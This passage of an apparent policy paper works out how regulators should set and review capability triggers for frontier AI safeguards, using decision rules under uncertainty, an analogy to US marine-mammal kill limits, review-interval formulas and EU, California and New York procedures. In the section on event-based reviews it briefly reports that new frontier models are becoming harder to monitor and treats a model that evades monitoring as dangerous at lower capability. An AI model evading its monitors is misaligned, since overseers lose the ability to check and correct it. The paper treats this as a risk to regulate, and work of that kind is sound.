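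The worst-case rule ignores probabilities and minimizes the largest possible loss. Suppose safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit for every month they are in force, and being without them once models are dangerous causes a loss of 10 units a month, so a month late is nine times as bad as a month early. The safeguards then have to be ready by the earliest date on which danger is possible. If growth could at most double and the reading could be at most one doubling too low, the trigger is 6 − 1.98 − 1 = 3.02 doublings, or 8 hours. If growth could triple, which would not surprise METR in Anthropic's case, the trigger is 4 hours. The loss ratio doesn't affect the trigger as long as being unprotected is worse than having the safeguards, so the answer depends entirely on what the regulator counts as possible.

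Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one the regulator could have made had it known the future. The difference is the regret, and the rule minimizes the largest regret. Let *a* be the earliest possible date of danger and *b* the latest. A regulator with safeguards ready at date *r* could regret being early by up to *b* − *r* months, at 1 unit a month, or late by up to *r* − *a* months, at 9 units. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

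*r* = *a* + (*b* − *a*) ÷ 10.

The safeguards should be ready by the date a tenth of the way from the earliest to the latest. If growth could be anywhere from half to double its past rate, and the measurement could be off by one doubling in either direction, the trigger is 17 hours.

This compromise makes the trigger depend too much on the slow case. If growth might fall to a quarter of its past rate instead of half, the latest date moves further away and the trigger rises to 27 hours. The regulator would then wait longer, even though the fast case is as likely and as dangerous as before. If progress might stop, there is no latest date and the trigger can't be calculated. An industry lobbyist could postpone the duty just by persuading officials that a long stagnation is conceivable.

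A third approach keeps several probability forecasts, or priors, without weighting them. The regulator finds each action's highest expected loss under any of the forecasts, then chooses the action for which that loss is lower. Suppose the forecasts are slow, steady and fast growth. Acting has its highest expected loss, 1, under slow growth, where it is almost certainly needless. Waiting has its highest expected loss, 9*p*, under fast growth. The regulator therefore acts once *p* exceeds about 11 percent under the fast-growth forecast, which happens at 10 hours.

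| Decision rule | What the regulator must supply | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate alone | One growth rate | 32 hours |
| Lowest expected loss, steady growth | One probability forecast | 20 hours |
| Minimax regret | Earliest and latest possible dates | 17 hours |
| Lowest expected loss, three growth rates | Three forecasts with weights | 14 hours |
| Several priors | Three forecasts without weights | 10 hours |
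| Worst case | The fastest possible growth and largest error | 8 hours |

All of these rules require judgment, but they move it from choosing weights to choosing which possibilities to list, where it is harder to see. A forecast with a 1 percent weight hardly affects the weighted answer, but it can by itself determine the answer under the several-priors rule. Published weights are better for costly duties because people can dispute them one at a time, while the several-priors rule suits cheap duties. If we apply the 10 percent rule to each forecast separately, the trigger is 10 hours under fast growth and 28 hours under slow growth. Between those levels the forecasts give different answers about whether to act, and the regulator needs reports and test results to find out which one is right.

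Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, raise the deeper objection that no one has thought of many of frontier AI's possible harms. They consider this worse than Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list what might happen but can't assign probabilities to it. A regulator can't assign a probability to a harm missing from its list, and none of the rules in the table can account for it.

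The objection applies to some parts of the trigger more than others. "A model will have a time horizon above 64 hours by June" is a well-defined event, and forecasters can find out whether they were right. The danger level and *L* are much more exposed, because they depend on knowing which harms a model could cause. In the model built by Carpenter and colleagues, an analyst who notices a kind of disaster with probability *π* misjudges its expected yearly loss by

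(*π* − 1) × frequency × average loss.

Suppose a disaster would happen once in 50 years and cost $50 billion, or $1 billion a year on average. An analyst with a 30 percent chance of thinking of it will underestimate the yearly loss by $0.7 billion on average. *L* will then be too low and the trigger too high.

Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate each one's probability and cost. The US terrorism insurance program has similarly asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. An AI regulator could use such scenarios to find dangers that need their own trigger. The estimates would still be rough, since nobody can check them against a disaster that hasn't happened. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that people who have imagined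 many disasters may become overconfident about the ones they have missed. For those, a regulator has to rely on broad duties, such as incident reporting, that don't presuppose a particular harm.

### A limit tested on simulated whales

US law has used a rule of this kind since 1994, to limit how many whales, seals and other marine mammals people may kill, mostly by accident in fishing gear. Bettridge (2023), in *Guidelines for Preparing Stock Assessment Reports*, sets out the current version for the National Marine Fisheries Service. The yearly limit for each population is

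minimum population × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor.

Congress required a minimum population figure that takes account of the precision of the data and gives "reasonable assurance" that there are at least that many animals. The agency uses the 20th percentile of the population estimate. If *N* is the estimate and *v* its coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate), the minimum is

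*N* ÷ exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + *v*²)).

Suppose a survey estimates 10,000 whales, and the limit is calculated with the default growth rate of 4 percent and the recovery factor of 0.5 for a population of unknown status. If *v* is 0.2, the minimum is about 8,460 and the limit is 85 deaths a year. If *v* is 0.8, the minimum is about 5,530 and the limit is 55. The poorer survey lowers the limit by about a third, even though the best estimate is the same.

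Researchers chose the 20th percentile by simulation. The agency's goal is a 95 percent probability that a population reaches and stays at a healthy level. The researchers created artificial populations of known size, generated imperfect surveys every four years, let people kill as many animals as the rule allowed, and tracked the populations. The 20th percentile was enough to meet the goal, although it sounds too lenient. This is probably partly because a new survey replaces a bad one after four years. If the agency had used the 5th percentile because its goal was 95 percent, it would have made the same mistake as the regulator who stacked separate margins.

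The recovery factor of 0.5 comes from later "bias trials", in which the data were wrong in ways that the surveys didn't reveal. It is enough even when surveys are eight years apart, but if the last survey is older than that, the agency normally has to lower its minimum population estimate to allow for changes since then.

An AI regulator could tune its trigger in the same way. It would simulate thousands of futures with different growth rates, reading errors and release dates, apply a simple rule to each, and count how often the safeguards came late. In the example, a regulator could get the same 20-hour trigger as the full calculation by allowing only for reading error, using the 92nd percentile of the frontier's time horizon and the best estimate for everything else. If fast and slow growth each have a 25 percent chance, the regulator would need to use the 99th percentile instead. Inspectors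 would have a one-line rule, and the simulations would show whether it meets the legislature's goal.

Simulations are reliable only if the growth rates in them are. ASCOBANS (2026), the international agreement that protects small whales, dolphins and porpoises in European waters, compared several limits with a goal of keeping populations at 80 percent of what their habitat can support. The true maximum growth rate affected the results most. For any given growth rate, it mattered little whether the goal had to be met with 50, 80 or 95 percent probability. The AI example is similar. Lowering the acceptable chance of being late from 50 percent to 5 percent reduces the trigger from 32 hours to 17, while going from slow growth to fast reduces it from 28 hours to 10.

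Biology limits how fast whales can multiply, and nothing comparable limits AI. At 4 percent a year, a whale population grows by 17 percent between surveys four years apart. On the fitted line, the AI frontier would double almost 12 times in that period. A fishery that has killed too many animals can usually stop while some are left, so errors in the rule can often be corrected, but a regulator may be unable to undo the harm from a catastrophic misuse of AI. Developers can also change their behavior to stay below a trigger. AI simulations therefore have to include faster growth than anyone has yet observed, as well as developers who game the test. There is also no special reason to use the 20th percentile outside fisheries.

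The US rule also has a gap that an AI law should avoid. The fisheries service wrote in the Federal Register (1995) that it listed the limit as "unknown" when it had no data on a population's size. The current guidelines still say that an undetermined limit is not the same as a limit of zero. Under this rule, poor data tighten the limit, but a complete absence of data removes it. An AI developer under the same rule would do better to withhold all its figures than to disclose imprecise ones, so the trigger has to include the cautious default for missing data.

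### Does caution punish ignorance?

Critics can fairly object that developers will bear the burden of the regulator's uncertainty. Much of the error in a time horizon comes from the test itself, which developers can do little about. Even if a model is safe, its developer's duty begins at 10 hours instead of 20 because the test is poor.

Ignoring the uncertainty, though, would shift its burden to the public. With a 32-hour trigger, the safeguards are late half the time whatever the reading error, but poor data make them later. When they are late, the average delay is 1.8 months with a reading error of 0.5 doublings and 4.4 months with an error of 1.34 doublings.

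Whoever can reduce the error most cheaply should pay for better measurement. Public money should fund timing people on long tasks, since every developer's reading depends on it. Developers should be responsible for errors that come from their own secrecy, and should get a higher trigger in return for disclosure. The marine mammal rule already works this way. If observers watch all of a fishery's activity and that fishery causes nearly all the deaths, the agency may raise the recovery factor above 0.5. In the AI example, halving the reading error raises the trigger from 20 hours to 24 and gives developers about another month before the duty begins.

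The other complaint is that caution blocks useful models. If a model that could help design medicines comes out late, patients lose its benefits, and that loss belongs in *C*. A regulator that counts only the developer's expenses will set the trigger too low. The omission may be small for the duty to build safeguards, because the developer can keep selling the model while it works on them, but it could be very large for a postponed release. At the 25 percent threshold in the table of duties, the regulator accepts that it may hold back three harmless models for each dangerous one it stops.

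*L* can also be too high. Carpenter and colleagues consider cases where "hyperanxious" estimates of a catastrophe lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI that it should have allowed. They expect separate underwriters to correct this by giving implausible scenarios a low probability. Their argument depends on the underwriters' errors shrinking as the imagined catastrophe grows. The errors seem at least as likely to grow, since insurers have the fewest records of the largest disasters. Separate estimators are still useful, because people who have just written a frightening scenario are poor judges of its probability.

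Worst-case reasoning can't settle this dispute, because both sides can use it. If a regulator may imagine a model that helps someone start a pandemic, a developer may imagine a delayed model that would have stopped one. Both choices then have a catastrophic worst case, and the regulator can choose between them only by asking how likely each catastrophe is. In the whale simulations, the only limit that ASCOBANS found compatible with its goal in every scenario was 0.2 percent of the population a year, but 0.7 percent was largely compatible unless the true growth rate was low. A regulator that ignores likelihood and insists on the limit that is safe in every scenario gives up more than two-thirds of what it could have allowed in most of them.

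## Setting the review interval

Whale populations grow slowly enough that surveys can be four years apart. AI capability grows far faster, so a regulator has to calculate how long a trigger can safely go without review.

### The longest safe interval

Suppose the best model is just below the trigger level on the day of a review, so the regulator does nothing. A better model could pass the trigger the next day, and the regulator would not act on it until the following review. Developers would then need the full lead time to put safeguards in force. The frontier keeps growing throughout, and it must not grow by more than the safety margin:

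(review interval + lead time) ÷ doubling time ≤ safety margin,

which gives

longest interval = safety margin × doubling time − lead time.

With a margin of two doublings and a lead time of four months, METR's original doubling-time estimate of seven months allows 2 × 7 − 4 = 10 months between reviews. The estimate of 3.6 months in METR's November update allows 2 × 3.6 − 4 = 3.2 months. The doubling time has roughly halved, but the interval has shrunk by about two-thirds because the lead time hasn't changed.

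The margin in this formula is what remains after allowing for errors. The 20-hour trigger in the last section was 1.7 doublings below the danger level of 64 hours. Growth during the lead time takes up 1.0 of those doublings, and errors in the reading and the forecast take up the other 0.7. That leaves no room for growth between reviews, so a regulator that doesn't watch continuously has to set a lower trigger.

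| Time between reviews | Trigger level |
|---|---|
| None (continuous watch) | 20 hours |
| 1 month | 17 hours |
| 3 months | 12 hours |
| 6 months | 7 hours |
| 12 months | 2.4 hours |

*Invented models V to Z, with steady growth and a one-in-ten chance of being late when the frontier passes the trigger just after a review.*

Yearly reviews would require a trigger of 2.4 hours, which model X had already passed eight months before model Z came out.

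### Using the fast end of the growth interval

METR's January figures for its new test include a doubling time of 2.9 months for models from 2024 onward. For models from 2023 onward, the slow end of the estimated range was 5.3 months. With the same margin and lead time, reviews could be 1.8 months apart at the faster rate and 6.6 months apart at the slower one.

A regulator that picks 3.2 months, in the middle of that range, could be wrong in either direction. If the true doubling time is 2.9 months, safeguards could be 1.4 months late. If the regulator instead reviews every 1.8 months and the true doubling time is 3.6 months, it carries out about three more reviews a year than necessary. Those reviews take staff time, but that is a small burden compared with dangerous models being available for weeks without safeguards. The regulator should therefore base its review schedule on the fastest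 growth rate in its estimated range.

At a doubling time of 1.8 months, the formula gives 2 × 1.8 − 4 = −0.4 months. A negative result means that no review interval is short enough, because the frontier will cross the whole margin before safeguards are ready even if the regulator notices the first model above the trigger immediately.

The regulator then has three options. It can widen the margin to three doublings, which lowers the trigger from 16 hours to 8 and allows a review interval of 1.4 months. It can cut the lead time to two months, which allows an interval of 1.6 months and which developers could manage if they built and tested most of the safeguards in advance. Or it can have duties start automatically when a developer's own test passes the trigger. This removes the wait for a review and any time the regulator spends on its decision, but developers still need time to build the safeguards.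 If the decision accounted for one of the four months of lead time, automatic duties leave three months of lead time and 0.6 months to spare. If none of these options is enough, developers have to postpone releases until the safeguards work.

Even automatic duties need reviews, because the trigger level can turn out to be wrong. For example, new evidence may show that models are dangerous at 32 hours instead of 64.

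### Reviews set off by events

The formula assumes smooth growth, but time horizons jump when new models are released. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had a time horizon of 12 hours. That single release would have used up 1.3 doublings of a two-doubling margin. A regulator should review the trigger whenever a model sets a new high, preferably before the model is released. Other large models don't require a review, and most large models trail the leaders.

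A reading outside the forecast's 80 percent range should also start a review, because the doubling time in the formula may be out of date. The European Commission may soon have more forecasts to check. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal for developers to estimate when their future models will exceed the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached. The Commission is also considering combining these forecasts across the industry. If it does, it should also keep the individual forecasts, since an industry average could hide one developer's error.

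A regulator has to start reviewing a test well before models reach the limit of what it can reliably measure. METR warned in May about readings above 16 hours, and its next update came six months later. If the frontier doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 1.7 times in six months. A regulator that needs six months to get a harder test should therefore start when the best model reaches about 5 hours, so that the new test is ready by the time models reach 16 hours.

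New training methods are harder to use as a trigger for reviews because developers may keep them secret, and the regulator may first learn of one from a surprising test result. A review would still have been worthwhile in autumn 2024, because reasoning models changed the pace of progress that year. Rules could require developers to report, in confidence, any method that greatly raises capability without more pre-training compute.

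Incidents can matter even when capability hasn't changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If monitoring is one of the safeguards, a model that evades it is dangerous at a lower level of capability, so regulators have to lower the trigger.

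Event-based reviews depend on someone noticing the event. A developer can use its best model internally for months without releasing it, and a safeguard planned to take four months can take seven without any announcement. Calendar reviews catch these cases. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for audits, with periodic checks of slow-moving areas such as governance, reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they would state the assumptions behind each finding and let the finding lapse when a key assumption fails. A trigger level could also come with a list of its assumptions, starting with the doubling time and the lead time.

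### Frequent checks and false alarms

Frequent checks produce false alarms. Even if a forecast is correct, one reading in ten will fall above its 80 percent range by chance. With four independent checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^4 = 34 percent. With twelve it is 72 percent. Repeated readings of the same model aren't independent, so the true figures would be lower, but the regulator also learns less from such readings.

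One remedy is to require a second measurement to confirm the first. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the chance that both readings are too high falls to 1 percent per check, or 11 percent a year with monthly checks. The other remedy is an alarm budget, in which the regulator sets the chance of a false alarm it will accept over the year, say 10 percent, and divides it among the checks. Each of twelve monthly checks then gets 0.83 percent, so a reading has to be much further above the forecast to trigger an alarm.

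Both remedies delay detection of real changes. Suppose readings scatter around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and growth suddenly rises from the fitted line's 0.25 doublings a month to 0.5, so the frontier moves ahead of the forecast by 0.25 doublings a month. The last column shows how long it takes before a single check has a 50% chance of raising the alarm, including two weeks for the second measurement where the rule requires one.

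| Rule for monthly checks | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Months until a check has an even chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above the 80 percent range | 72 percent | 2.6 |
| Two independent readings above it | 11 percent | 4.2 |
| Alarm budget of 10 percent a year | 10 percent | 4.8 |

The second measurement is slightly faster than the budget here, but only if it is independent. If the two readings' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the yearly chance of a false alarm rises from 11 to 33 percent. Rerunning the same tasks is therefore a poor way to confirm a result, so the regulator needs a second set. Waiting for the next model would also provide new evidence, but in the invented series that takes four months, which is longer than one doubling.

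The lead time should include any delay for confirming a reading. A two-week delay would shorten the 3.2-month review interval to 2.7 months. The regulator can avoid most of the harm from that delay by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. A single high reading justifies a review or a request for more test results, but costly duties should wait for the second measurement. Readings below the range can wait for the next scheduled review because, at worst, they suggest that the trigger is too low.

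Staffing also limits how often a regulator can review models. At METR's pace, one team would need five to ten weeks each quarter to test one model from each of five developers. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### How long the law takes to change a threshold

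The European Union has the quickest legal procedure of the three jurisdictions but no schedule for using it. Under Article 51, the European Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act (a regulation it adopts itself under powers in the law) "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Article 97 requires it to consult experts from each member state first. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months, or both can shorten it by saying early that they won't object. If drafting and consultation take two months, which is optimistic, a change takes five to eight months.

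The European Commission's *Article 112*, as it stood in April 2026, sets a yearly review of the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices, but not of the compute threshold. Broader reports on the law begin in August 2028.

In practice, the Commission has taken much longer to decide whether to act. In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update the threshold, which France and Germany wanted to raise to spare local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among those priorities. But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), and in October Rijo still gave the level as 10^25. Meanwhile, the EU passed a set of amendments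 to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, and they came into force on 27 July 2026 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Full legislation took eight months when lawmakers faced a deadline, so the lack of a deadline for the threshold seems to be a bigger obstacle than the procedure.

The EU can act faster on a single model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the AI Act's scientific panel may send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may investigate after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, require risk mitigation and have a model withdrawn, according to its *The Commissions’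 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But it doesn't have to act, and Article 90 sets no deadline. An alert also leaves the threshold unchanged for other models.

California has a review schedule, but its procedure is slower. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes the state's duty to reassess SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The Department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, so they will be seven months old when the first report is due. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier doubles 1.9 times in seven months, which uses up nearly the whole margin in the example.

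The Department can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Lawmakers had considered quicker arrangements. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A new statute can take almost a year to come into effect, as SB 53 did after its introduction on 7 January 2025, a date given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

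California's reassessment is also based on the frontier rather than on danger. The Department must check that "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier of AI development, so it could reasonably recommend raising the threshold even if models trained with 10^26 FLOP had just become dangerous. A legislature concerned about danger should ask for a separate recommendation on it.

New York will start later, on 1 January 2028, when a new office in the Department of Financial Services must begin publishing a yearly report with any recommended updates to the law (New York State Senate). The office can also make rules, a power that *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) contrasts with California's reliance on recommendations. But IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes it as a power to implement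 the act, and the 10^26 figure is in the act, so changing it probably requires a new statute. Lawmakers introduced the original RAISE bill on 27 March 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025), and the law takes effect 21 months later, though a bill that changed only one number might pass sooner.

Developers can revise their frameworks fastest. Both state laws require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Neither law sets a retesting interval or, as Gluck notes, explicitly requires any specific test. A framework must describe what would prompt an update, but the developer chooses the criteria. However, large developers must provide risk summaries with each new or substantially modified frontier model. For internal use, summaries are due every three months, although New York's office can agree to a different schedule.

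| Procedure | Scheduled reassessment | Estimated time to change the level | Longest wait until new safeguards are in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | None | 5 to 8 months | 9 to 12 months after the Commission starts work |
| California statute | Yearly from 2027 | 12 months | 28 months |
| New York statute | Yearly from 2028 | 21 months | 37 months |
| Developer's framework | At least yearly | Up to 1 month | 17 months |

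*The last column adds the time between reassessments, the time to change the level and four months to build safeguards.*

For a compute threshold, the growth that matters is the improvement in training methods. On the fastest of Epoch AI's estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls 5.3-fold a year, or 49-fold over California's 28 months. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start would then take about 2 × 10^24, far below the threshold. On the slowest estimate, the compute needed would still fall almost fourfold over the same period. California's threshold can work as an early filter, but the state can't rely on revising it in time to catch a new danger.

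Information arrives much faster than the law can change. Reports on internal use come every three months, which roughly matches the 3.2-month interval in the example. The AI Board heard a review of technological developments on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, according to Uuk. Either the reports or the Board's meetings could prompt regular checks of the threshold if the law required an official to make them.

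### Stable rules and changing numbers

Developers need stable rules because they commit money and chips to a training run months in advance. If a regulator lowers a compute threshold halfway through a run, the developer faces duties it couldn't have planned for. California's criteria reflect this concern by requiring the Department of Technology to aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Frequent changes also give lobbyists more opportunities to influence the rules, and they make it harder to compare reports from year to year.

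The effect of a threshold can change even if its value doesn't. Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, so smaller developers will take on duties without any change in the law. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to update a threshold's value and replace the metric if necessary. Developers can plan for a changing threshold if they know when and how it will change.

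A law can provide that by fixing a formula and letting an agency update the inputs, as the US does for marine mammals. Rearranging the interval formula gives

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^((review interval + lead time) ÷ doubling time).

If the danger level is 64 hours, reviews take place every three months and the lead time is four months, the trigger is 32 hours at a doubling time of seven months, 17 hours at 3.6 months and 12 hours at 2.9 months, before any allowance for measurement error. A developer could calculate next year's trigger under several growth rates, and disputes would shift to the inputs. The choice of starting year alone can change the estimated doubling time by half or more, so the law should also specify which data the agency uses and who estimates the doubling time.

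Expiry dates put pressure on an agency that keeps postponing its reviews. If a trigger lapsed on its expiry date, developers would gain by delaying the review, so an overdue trigger should become stricter. In the example, the trigger level could halve for every 3.6 months the review is late, which matches the expected growth. After a long enough delay, the trigger would cover harmless models, so the automatic reduction should apply only to light duties such as reporting.

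An agency could set an interim trigger to cover the delay between an alarm and a final decision. For example, it could halve the trigger from 16 hours to 8 as soon as a measurement exceeds the forecast range. The lower trigger would lapse after three months unless a second measurement confirmed the first, so a false alarm would leave developers with the extra duties for one quarter. The EU's procedure currently leaves little room for this, because a delegated act takes effect early only if both Parliament and the Council agree.

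The Commission proposed another compromise for the AI Act's high-risk rules. The duties would start once the Commission decided that standards and guidelines were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to the Council of the EU document describing the proposal, these end dates provide predictability. A review of the triggers could work the same way, taking place by a fixed date, or earlier if certain events occur.

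The case for keeping a trigger stable is strongest when a regulator wants to raise it, because a late increase leaves some needless duties in place, while a late reduction leaves the public unprotected. The law should therefore let regulators lower a trigger quickly but require more evidence to raise it. Each reduction should have an expiry date, so that a series of false alarms doesn't push the trigger steadily downward.

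### A review protocol

The figures in this protocol come from the example with a two-doubling margin and a four-month lead time.

1. Before the review, write down the trigger level, the danger level, the lead time and the last forecast with its 80 percent range.
2. Collect readings for the newest frontier models, including those in internal use, on a single version of the test.
3. Check for events since the last review: a new high, a reading outside the range, a test within two doublings of its ceiling, a new training method or a serious incident. Any of these starts a review at once, without waiting for the scheduled date.
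4. If a reading is above the range, start the reporting duties and measure the model again within two weeks, using different tasks.
5. Update the interval for the doubling time and take the fast end, here 2.9 months.
6. Update the lead time from how long developers actually took to build their last safeguards, and add the time for confirmation and any legal procedure.
7. Subtract the allowance for measurement and forecast error from the safety margin, then calculate the next interval. With two doublings left and a lead time of four months, it is 1.8 months.
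8. If the interval is negative or too short for the staff available, lower the trigger, shorten the lead time or make the duties automatic. Postpone releases if safeguards would still be late.
9. Lower the trigger immediately on an interim basis if the evidence calls for it. Raise it only at a scheduled review, after two successive reviews support the increase.
10. Publish the level, the inputs, the reasons and the date of the next review, along with the stricter level that will apply if the agency misses that date.
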